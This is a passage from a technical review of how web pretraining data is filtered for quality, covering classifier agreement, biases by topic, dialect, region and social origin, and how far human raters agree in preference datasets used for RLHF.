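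Two of the three tests also involve no people. In the first, Reflection's classifiers predicted labels from the same language model that had labelled their training data, so a high score mainly shows that they copied that model well. The hand-picked pages are a fairer test, though Reflection chose them to have unambiguous labels, whereas the DCLM volunteers disagreed on nearly half of a random sample. The outcome measures differ too, since Reflection used prediction error on web text from its own test collection and Li and colleagues used answers to benchmark questions.

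The two studies conflict less than they appear to. On the hand-picked pages, Reflection's best classifier led DCLM's by 26 points of ROC-AUC, while AskLLM led the fastText filters by only about 9. Reflection's final corpus also includes the top 45% of English web text, so the order of middling pages matters, and ROC-AUC measures that. The comparison by Li and colleagues kept only the top 15%, which makes most of what ROC-AUC measures irrelevant. Agreement with a careful judge therefore looks like a reasonable way to reject a bad classifier, but there is little evidence that it can identify the best of several decent ones.

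### When one model does all the labelling

Reflection's labels came from one language model, as is now usual. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes how the company Essential AI used this approach on a very large scale. The company had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, label a sample of web pages under twelve headings, including subject, reasoning depth and technical correctness. It then trained a model about a sixtieth of the size to reproduce the labels and ran that model on 23.6 billion documents.

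A single annotator like this makes labels consistent but removes any record of disagreement. Suppose three trained people would give one page scores of 1, 3 and 5, and another page three 3s. A language model may well give both pages a 3, and a classifier trained on its scores cannot learn that the pages differ. Essential AI's scheme allows a second label when a document fits two categories, which can capture some ambiguity, but only when the one model detects it. Ali and colleagues collected three scores per page from each language model and combined them. This averages out variation in a model's own scores but doesn't show whether a person would have scored the page differently.

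Adding a second model may not solve this, because the panels of language models described in earlier sections shared many of their errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a newer and quite different mix of models. They compared three language models with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They expected such different designs to make different errors, but these models also shared many of theirs.

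The table shows their results for material that people had scored on ordered scales. The measure is quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The human label is the raters' average score, rounded to a whole level.

| Material | Models with each other | Models with the human label | One person with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
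| Single turns of dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in conversations about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in conversations between personas | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In every row, the models agree with each other more than with people. Noisy human labels explain some of this gap. In four of the six rows that report agreement among people, the models matched the human label better than one person matched the other raters.

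The results differ for the essays, which are the material most like web documents. People agreed with each other fairly well on them, at 0.50, but the models' agreement with the human label was only 0.18. On six of the seven kinds of material, all four models gave lower scores on average than people did, which lowers this kind of kappa even if the ranking is good. Rounding adds to the effect on the essays, where 47% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded those up. A uniform shift like this would matter to a developer who keeps every page with a score of 3 or more, but not to one who keeps the top 10% of pages.

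The language models also tended to make the same errors as Jev. When Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, they gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors too. None of the material came from a web crawl, so the exact figures may not apply to web pages. But filter developers use the same procedure, in which a model applies written criteria to a text, and agreement between two models is weaker evidence about a page than agreement between two people.

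### How far classifiers agree

Classifiers based on different ideas of quality can disagree sharply, even though general-purpose language models tend to agree. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) scored 462,494 documents with twelve classifiers and compared the rankings. The DCLM classifier correlated weakly with most of the others and at −0.459 with Nvidia's Nemotron quality classifier. Taken at face value, the negative correlation means that pages ranked high by one tend to be ranked low by the other.

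Language probably accounts for much of that negative figure. About half of the websites in the sample are not in English, and both classifiers learned from English text. The median DCLM score was 0.0005 for English sites and 0.29 for the rest, while Nemotron's medians were 0.49 and 0.37 respectively. Because the classifiers rank the two groups in opposite orders, pooling the groups can make the overall correlation negative even if the classifiers agree about English pages. Developers of English corpora normally remove other languages first, so the conflict should be milder in practice. Some disagreement remains, though, as the previous section reported that the DCLM-based and FineWeb-Edu classifiers shared only 368 of their top 1,000 web domains.

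Ostendorff also found that for ten of the classifiers, 43% to 62% of the variation in scores was between websites rather than between pages of the same site. Choosing a classifier therefore means, to a large extent, choosing which websites a model is trained on.

Simple rules can also conflict with classifiers. Reflection tested a widely used set of rules, covering things like symbols and repeated phrases, on the mathematical, scientific and programming pages in its final corpus. The rules would have removed 80–88% of that text, or about 13% of all the distinct text Beam learned from. Rules written for ordinary prose evidently misclassify formulas and code as junk.

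### Keeping pages that either filter or both filters accept

A developer with two filters can keep the pages that either one accepts, or only those that both accept. Which is better depends on how the filters' errors are related. Suppose that one page in five is useful, and that each filter accepts 40% of the useful pages and 2.5% of the others:

| Rule | Share of crawl kept | Kept pages that are useful | Useful pages found |
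|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Either filter, independent errors | 16.8% | 76% | 64% |
| Both filters, independent errors | 3.3% | 98% | 16% |
| Both filters, same bad pages accepted | 5.2% | 62% | 16% |

Accepting pages that pass either filter keeps many more useful pages and lowers purity only slightly. Requiring pages to pass both gives a very clean but tiny corpus, provided the filters' errors are independent. In the last row, both filters accept the same bad pages, perhaps because both reward a polished style, but their choices among useful pages are still independent. Requiring both then gives a worse corpus than using one filter, because the second filter removes more of the useful pages but none of the remaining bad ones.

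Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset takes the more inclusive approach. It combines the scores of three classifiers and, as Ostendorff describes, sorts pages into five quality tiers. This suits long training runs, which need a lot of text.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) selects web pages by agreement between corpora. Several research groups have published web corpora for the same languages, each with its own filtering. Alrashed and Orabona pooled these corpora for Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, then searched for near-copies with MinHash, which reduces each document to a short signature so that a computer can compare billions of them with little computation. Developers already do this to remove duplicates, so the method adds almost no work. Its new step is to keep only pages that appear in at least two corpora, counting each corpus as a vote for the page. In Arabic, this cut 178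 billion tokens to 54 billion.

They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens from each selection. The scores below are averages over benchmark tasks, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora, duplicates removed | Pages in at least two corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
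| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |

The middle column is a fairer comparison than the best single corpus, which Alrashed and Orabona emphasise, because it pools the same sources without requiring agreement. Compared with that pool, requiring agreement raised scores in Arabic, made almost no difference in Turkish and slightly lowered scores in Hindi. Agreement helped more when Alrashed and Orabona removed pages that appeared only in the best corpus. Pages with two votes then scored 0.203 in Turkish, against 0.191 for the whole pool, and 0.152 in Arabic, against 0.144. In Arabic, the pages with two votes also did better than a corpus filtered by a quality classifier.

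The votes are not fully independent. One of the corpora, CulturaX, was assembled partly from the multilingual version of C4, which is also in the pool, so a page in both may have passed only one filter but received two votes. A missing vote may not mean that a page was rejected, because the corpus's makers may never have crawled it. Relying on votes can therefore miss good pages. Nearly 94% of the documents in ArabicWeb24, the best single Arabic corpus, survived the removal of duplicates, which suggests that the other corpora had few of them. Alrashed and Orabona treat agreement as a sufficient sign of quality, but not a necessary one.

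### Repeating better pages more often

Developers can also reduce the effect of a doubtful score by using it to set how often a page appears in training, as Olmo 3 does. If repetitions increase gradually from tier to tier, a page that moves up or down one tier gains or loses only a fraction of a repetition, except at the bottom, where pages below a cutoff are still excluded.

Reflection divided its English web text into twenty tiers of equal size and tested how many to keep, repeating the kept tiers equally to fill the same training budget. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers, and the largest with the top six. Since the final run would be much longer than any of these tests, Reflection kept nine. It then repeated the highest tiers about twice, and the nine tiers about 1.5 times on average. This gave roughly 10% better compute efficiency than repeating them all equally. Replacing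 the DCLM classifier gave a 35% gain, so for Reflection, how the pages were ranked seems to have mattered more than how often each tier was repeated, although the two figures have different baselines.

The schedule is also much flatter than Olmo 3's, so it relies less on fine distinctions among the best pages. The shift from three tiers to six suggests that the best cutoff depends on the length of the training run. Li and colleagues chose the top 10% in tests with 138 billion training tokens. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, and a cutoff that strict would have meant repeating the same pages many times.

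## Which writing and which writers the filters favour

The strictness of a cutoff also affects whose pages survive it. Suppose that two groups of texts are equally good, and that scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Every rater, however, marks the second group down by half a standard deviation, perhaps because of its dialect or layout. If the cutoff lies $c$ standard deviations above the first group's mean, the shares of the two groups that pass are

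$$P_1 = 1 - \Phi(c) \qquad\qquad P_2 = 1 - \Phi(c + 0.5)$$

where $\Phi(c)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $c$. For a cutoff that passes 10% of the first group, $c$ is 1.28, and only 3.7% of the second group passes.

| First group passing | Second group passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 |

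The ratio grows because raising the cutoff removes the lowest-scoring texts that had passed, and the second group's share is largest among those. If the groups are the same size, the first has $e^{0.5x + 0.125}$ times as many texts as the second at any score $x$. That is 1.1 times as many at the first group's mean, 2.2 times at the 10% cutoff and 3.6 times at the 1% cutoff.

Adding raters with the same bias would widen the gap between the groups. Suppose a single rater's reliability within each group is 0.34, as for journal reviewers. Averaging ten raters cancels much of their independent error, which shrinks the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 0.64. The penalty stays at 0.5, so it amounts to 0.78 standard deviations, and a cutoff that passes 10% of the first group passes only 1.9% of the second.

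The example assumes that the two groups are equally good. Studies of real filters can easily measure how much scores differ between groups, but they rarely have an independent measure of quality to show how much of the difference is bias.

### Topic and genre

The best-established finding is that the filters favour certain topics. In the largest audit, *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. From these pages they inferred each site's subject and country, whether a person or an organisation ran it, and often the person's occupation. They then ran another page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four that check whether a page is in English. For most filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. A filter that favoured no group would remove or keep 10% of each.

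A rebuilt version of GPT-3's filter placed 38% of correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' pages in the top tenth, and 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages in the bottom tenth. These preferences depended on the reference set. A filter built on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages, while one built on Wikipedia favoured sopranos, conductors and composers. In a regression by Lucy and colleagues, many topics affected quality scores more than a site's region or whether an individual ran it.

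A filter may be right to prefer some topics, since a page about physics may well teach a model more than a page about kitchen fittings. The clearest evidence that filters score text on topic rather than quality comes from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, in which Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students. Examiners had already marked the essays, and their marks correlated with the filter's scores at only 0.12. The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored nearly 70 percentage points higher than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group, a gap that differences in writing quality are unlikely to explain.

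The filter did no better against two other measures of quality. It gave similar scores to about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. This is unsurprising, because the score reflects only how the wording of the reference set differs from that of the web. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and even lower than amateur fan fiction.

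In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from its choice of topics and formats. They sorted a crawl of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections, and recorded the mix that each filter selected. They drew random pages in the same proportions and trained a one-billion-parameter model on them. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 51.6% without a quality filter, 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu filter and 53.8% with random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mix. The mix alone accounted for 84% of the filter's gain, though this figure comes from differences of two or three points. It accounted for only 35% of the DCLM classifier's gain, so more of that gain evidently comes from choosing among pages with the same topic and format.

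### Social origin

Gururangan and colleagues also ran their filter on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, and matched each school to census data. They expected articles from schools in richer areas to be closer to the professional writing in the reference set, and this was what they found. Articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools or from areas that were more urban, had more graduates or had more expensive homes.

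Each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. But together, the regression coefficients imply a gap of about 11 points between a wholly rural area where 20% of adults have degrees and homes cost $100,000, and a wholly urban one where the figures are 60% and $400,000. A gap of this size could noticeably change the mix of authors, because under GPT-3's lottery, described earlier, a page that scores 0.36 is about 1.8 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.25.

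Scores differed even more by topic. Among 10,000 student opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. The comparison of schools did not control for topic. If students in cities write more about national politics, the filter could disfavour rural schools without responding to anything rural in the writing. The school and census data explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. Nobody graded the articles, so some of the gap may reflect better editing at schools with more money.

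The results of Lucy and colleagues only partly fit the same pattern. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was weak, and a country's economic output made no significant difference. Every filter favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editors. For example, a widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. A filter can therefore favour the writing of educated city-dwellers and still remove many pages by businesses.

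### Dialect

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language in twelve training corpora. Many African Americans speak this variety of English, which has its own grammar, such as "he be driving" for a habitual action. A classifier trained on tweets identified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in these corpora as African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, which they used as a baseline because its filter is so strict, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb, the corpus its pages come from. In the model at the start of this section, a gap that large would need a penalty of well over one standard deviation. But much of the gap may not be due to a penalty for dialect, because a filter for educational pages would reject song lyrics and casual chat in any variety of English.

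They also compared two versions of C4, an older corpus whose makers dropped any page containing a banned word. By their count, this rule removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language but under 8% of all documents. It shows how a crude rule can affect one group far more than others, though it filters on single words and is not a quality classifier.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, so including an encyclopaedia does not always produce this bias.

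This test is only limited evidence about dialect. It used pages to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, but when three native speakers checked C4 texts that scored that high, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many texts the classifier labelled as African American Language were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne, so the filters may have been marking down keyword spam about rappers. The African American Language pages were also about a third shorter on average, and many filters favour longer pages.

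In a second test, with material known to be in African American Language or closely associated with it, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than tweets or hip-hop lyrics, so genre evidently matters within a dialect too. It is well established that corpora contain little African American Language, but it is unclear how much of the shortage comes from filters penalising dialect.

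Adding more such text would not be a simple remedy either. The native speakers judged about half of the C4 texts with features of the dialect unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The three, who had all studied linguistics, agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (kappa 0.62). But kappa was only 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate for a language model to generate, and −0.02 on whether it reinforced a stereotype, so they would not choose the same texts.

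### Style and length

To separate the effect of style from that of content, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two Nvidia classifiers rose from about 1.2 to 1.6. The FineWeb-Edu average also rose in all 26 subject areas in a further test with 20,000 pages from each.

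At the usual cutoff of 3, rewriting would move about 5% to 7% of pages from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper reports 7% in the abstract but 6% in the body. Either figure is large, since the filter normally keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that anyone who wanted to get material into a training corpus could exploit this.

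This is the strongest evidence that presentation itself affects scores, because the same pages scored higher after rewriting. Some of the increase is justified, however, since the FineWeb-Edu prompt awards points for coherence and clear writing, and a rewrite by a capable model may well be clearer than the original. People would have to score both versions to determine how much is justified.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the language model that supplied the training labels. They cited the 0.77-point gap, described earlier, between its scores and students' scores on a sample of 100 pages. That gap probably overstates how much the model overrates pages in general. The sample contained similar numbers of pages at every score the model had given, while most web pages deserve low scores, so it would have included many pages that the model had overrated by chance.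 More careful raters would score those pages lower even if the model did not overrate pages in general. A model that overrated every page by the same amount would also raise the scores of the original and the rewritten version equally, so uniform overrating alone cannot explain why rewriting helps.

Many filters also respond to length, and whether they favour long or short pages depends on the reference set. In the student opinion pieces, doubling the number of words raised the score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages scored higher on eight of nine filters. Nait Saada and colleagues found the opposite with a reference set of short texts.

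### Language and region

Filters meant to remove other languages from an English corpus also remove English pages, more often from some parts of the world than others. One of the language filters that Lucy and colleagues tested was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Part of the difference comes from topic, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a low-scoring group about products and equipment. Even after the researchers controlled for topic and length, all four language filters scored pages from Asia lowest.

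The researchers read some of the rejected paragraphs and found two causes. Some paragraphs were in English but full of foreign names, and the filters misclassified them as another language. Others came from pages that mixed languages, for instance by giving the same text in English and Chinese. Rejecting the first kind is an error, but whether to reject the second depends on what the corpus is for. A developer could also keep the English paragraphs from a mixed page instead of judging the page as a whole.

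The evidence that filters favour some regions over others is strong for language filters and mixed for quality filters. The rule set mentioned above removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, a modest gap that topic might explain. Classifiers trained on English can rate text in other languages too high or too low, as the DCLM and Nvidia classifiers did in Ostendorff's comparison.

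### Better benchmark results as a defence

Defenders of these filters usually argue that they produce better models. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered text in languages such as Chinese, German and Arabic could match the baseline with as little as 15% of the tokens. Much of the text that filters remove is also no loss. Lucy and colleagues looked at pages from the most heavily filtered topics and found many bare lists of product names and specifications.

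Which text developers consider high quality may depend on the benchmark they use to judge filters, though. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of topics and formats that would most improve scores on each of two tests. For MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the best mix had much more science, history and health. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it had more about hobbies, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU accuracy from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 57.5% to 56.0%.

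Part of the gain may also come from leaked test questions. *Gaperon* reports that the DCLM classifier ranks every question from MMLU, and from a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%. If copies of those questions are on the web, keeping only the top 5% of pages makes them about 20 times as common in the training data.

Benchmarks also cannot reveal a loss that they do not test for. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) compared the cultural topics in FineWeb and its multilingual successor with those in existing tests of cultural knowledge. Some regions had more than a hundred times as much text as others, and 21% of the combinations of region and topic had no benchmark. The web itself is uneven, so filters may not have caused the differences in the amount of text, but a filter could widen them without affecting any published score.

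The gains may also shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of many sizes on a random sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, in most cases until results stopped improving or they ran out of compute. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest prediction error, even on text from FineWeb-Edu.

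The sample held only 670 million tokens, and the full DCLM filter left about 14 million, so the models were trained on the filtered text many times over. Real developers are not yet this short of text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that at around $10^{30}$ operations, training on an entire pool of 240 trillion tokens might become better than training on a version cleaned with simple rules. By their formula, that is roughly 700 times the compute needed to train a trillion-parameter model on the pool once. So filtering remains useful for now, but their result is evidence against the idea that rejected text is harmful in itself.

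### Whether the skew reaches the model

A second defence is that a skewed corpus need not produce a skewed model, especially after the later stages of training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) has evidence on both sides. Political content was so similar across corpora (average correlation 0.96) that the study concludes filtering has little effect on it. But the stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with models' stances on policy issues, which suggests that what remains after filtering does matter.

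Two corpora can correlate almost perfectly even if one leans much further left, and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranged from 1.6 to 6.2 across the corpora. The correlation between data and models doesn't show that the data caused the models' stances, although that is the obvious explanation.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the filter and trained a model on the result. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers removed toxic text before training. Prediction error rose on text about every group examined, but it rose more for women than for men and more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans. Without the filter, the errors for women and men were almost equal, at 3.414 and 3.412, so the gap came from the filter. Error rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest to predict without the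 filter.

This filter targeted harmful text, and the models are now old, but developers still use such filters alongside quality filters. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four of them. Among sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, C4's list of banned words flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. Because these percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they show which filter reacts to a group but not how often mentions of that group are lost overall.

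Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for a whole crawl may be lower. The students agreed on 85% of their judgements, with a kappa of 0.46.

Filters for image-and-caption training data show a similar pattern. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a common filter was more likely to exclude material related to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions. *No Filter* (2024) tested another filter, which keeps only English captions. Models trained with it did better on two standard benchmarks but worse at recognising objects and places from outside the West, with the greatest loss for photographs from poorer households. The benchmarks favoured the filter because their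 images were mostly Western and included little of what it had removed.

So a filter's skew can affect the model trained on the filtered data, at least when the filter removes toxic text or foreign-language captions. None of these experiments compared how well language models trained with and without a quality filter handle African American Language or news from rural areas. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether the biases in quality scores matter, and it would not need a large model.

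### Filtering within topics

In the example of the two groups, a separate cutoff for each group would remove the effect of the penalty. A developer who keeps the top 10% of each group gets equally good texts from both, because the penalty does not change the order within a group. Wettig and colleagues did this with combinations of topic and format. They first decided how much text to take from each combination, then used the quality filter only to choose pages within it. They chose the amounts to suit both MMLU and HellaSwag.

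| Selection | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| Chosen mix, random pages | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| Chosen mix, FineWeb-Edu filter within it | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |

Filtering within topics and formats kept almost all of the gain on MMLU and turned the loss on HellaSwag into a large gain. The same method raised the DCLM classifier's average from 55.1 to 56.1, which made the two filters nearly equal. Selection can therefore be less biased without reducing accuracy. Ettinger and colleagues likewise set each topic's share of the data for Olmo 3 separately from the ranking of pages within that topic.

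This remedy replaces the classifier's weighting of topics with one that somebody has to choose. Wettig and colleagues based theirs on two benchmarks, so a topic that neither covers could still be underrepresented. A developer could instead base the weighting on the audience a model is meant to serve, but would then have to defend that choice openly.

Separate cutoffs also work only for groups that a developer can identify. If a filter gives lower scores to a dialect or an informal style that occurs in every topic, filtering within topics leaves the penalty in place. Sorting pages by their writers' dialect or background would be much harder, given how often the dialect classifier mislabelled lists of rappers as African American Language, and it would raise privacy concerns. Keeping every page that passes at least one of several filters can reduce such penalties, but only if the filters do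 not all give low scores to the same writing.

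## How far people agree on which answer is better

Preference data record people's judgements more directly than a quality filter does, because each label starts as a person's choice between two answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected a large open dataset of this kind. Nvidia took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and had two of 17 language models answer each one. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Each person chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both answers as invalid. They then explained the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult a language model. More than 6,400 people took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering.

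Nvidia then reduced these verdicts to one label per pair. It discarded any pair that someone had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it kept the three verdicts closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. Otherwise it used their rounded average as the label. Raters could not choose a tie, but some rounded averages were zero, and Nvidia left those pairs out of reward-model training.

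### Agreement in early and recent datasets

Early projects collected less data per pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the data behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so its agreement figure must come from the minority that more than one contractor labeled. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers, whom it had chosen mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model. An older OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), compared summaries and left out comparisons on which a rater had no preference.

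Later studies varied what raters judged. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers give either one overall preference or separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, and *RMB* (2024) also measured agreement on helpfulness and safety separately. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

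| Dataset | Year | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2020 | 72% |
| InstructGPT, contractors who labelled training data | 2022 | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, a separate group of contractors | 2022 | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, researchers with crowdworkers | 2022 | about 63% |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference | 2023 | 61.7% |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness / safety | 2023 | 69.0% / 66.5% |
| RMB, helpfulness / harmlessness | 2024 | 70% / 86% |
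| Research reports | 2026 | 71.4% |
| Persuasive arguments | 2026 | 56.0% |

If each side wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so agreement of 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and 63% to 0.26. The recent figures are no higher than the early ones, and agreement seems to depend more on the task than on the year. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement by five to seven points in *Safe RLHF*, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how to weigh one against the other.

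Two raters could agree 72% of the time because every pair has a better answer, which each rater picks 83% of the time ($0.83^2 + 0.17^2 = 0.72$), or because everyone agrees on 44% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. The majority of three labels would match another rater 78% of the time in the first case and 72% in the second. For the summaries, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so most of the disagreement behaved like independent error around a shared preference. However, raters can check a summary against the original text, while many chatbot requests have no such text to check the answer against.

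A model trained on raters' labels can match the majority more often than two raters match each other, because it can learn the common view. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model's choice matched the majority's on 72.0% of pairs, while two people agreed on only 56.0%. The study of research reports is therefore too pessimistic in treating its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels.

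Nvidia's own agreement figure for HelpSteer3 is far higher, a weighted kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing outlying verdicts and contested pairs. This filter can produce high agreement by itself. If three raters chose among the six grades at random, 28% of pairs would pass the filter's two-point rule, and the weighted kappa on those pairs would be 0.83.

The effect also appears in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes the previous version of the dataset. Kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines and removed outlying verdicts and untrusted raters. It rose to 0.791 after they dropped the samples on which the remaining scores differed most. Altogether, they and their contractor excluded about half of all annotations. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024)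 went back to the unfiltered verdicts and found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for preferences, compared with 0.268 for MultiPref, another open dataset.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

Researchers can also use MultiPref to test whether hiring different people would change the labels. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, so for about half the dataset an analyst needs a rule to decide which answer the experts preferred. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite answers on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs.

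To avoid such rules, Jha relied on the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In the remaining disagreements, one group called a tie. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs on which each group agrees internally are probably easier to judge than the rest.

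This does not yet show that experts and crowdworkers want different things, because two panels from the same group would sometimes reach opposite verdicts by luck. Ignore ties, and suppose that any two raters agree with probability $a$ and that all pairs of answers are equally hard. Among cases where two panels of two are each unanimous, the share with opposite winners is then

$$\frac{(1-a)^2}{2a^2}$$

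For $a = 0.7$, a typical rate in preference data, this gives 9.2%, the same rate Jha observed. A simple test would be to regroup the four raters into two mixed panels, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed panels conflicted as often as the original ones, the difference between experts and crowdworkers would be mostly noise. Either way, a developer who hired two other people would get the opposite label on a fair number of pairs.

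Yet both groups ranked the six models identically. Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench, an older benchmark judged by both its authors and recruited experts. On 246 comparisons where neither group was split internally, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time but ranked that benchmark's six models in the same order.

The ranking is stable because it uses win rates averaged over many comparisons. Each model takes part in about 960 of the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons, and experts and crowdworkers pick opposite winners in about 88 of those. If switching from experts to crowdworkers turns 46 of a model's losses into wins and 42 of its wins into losses, its win rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. Jha's actual shifts ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 points. Two neighbouring models swap places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between their win rates, and the five gaps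 were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points.

On a larger leaderboard, more models share the same range of win rates, so the gaps shrink. Jha treats the difference between two models' shifts as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and spreads $K$ models evenly over the observed range of 20.1 points. If swaps between neighbours are independent, the chance of at least one is roughly

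$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{20.1/(K-1)}{2.6}\right)^{K-1}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Jha gives 0.28 for six models, 0.86 for ten and 0.9997 for twenty.

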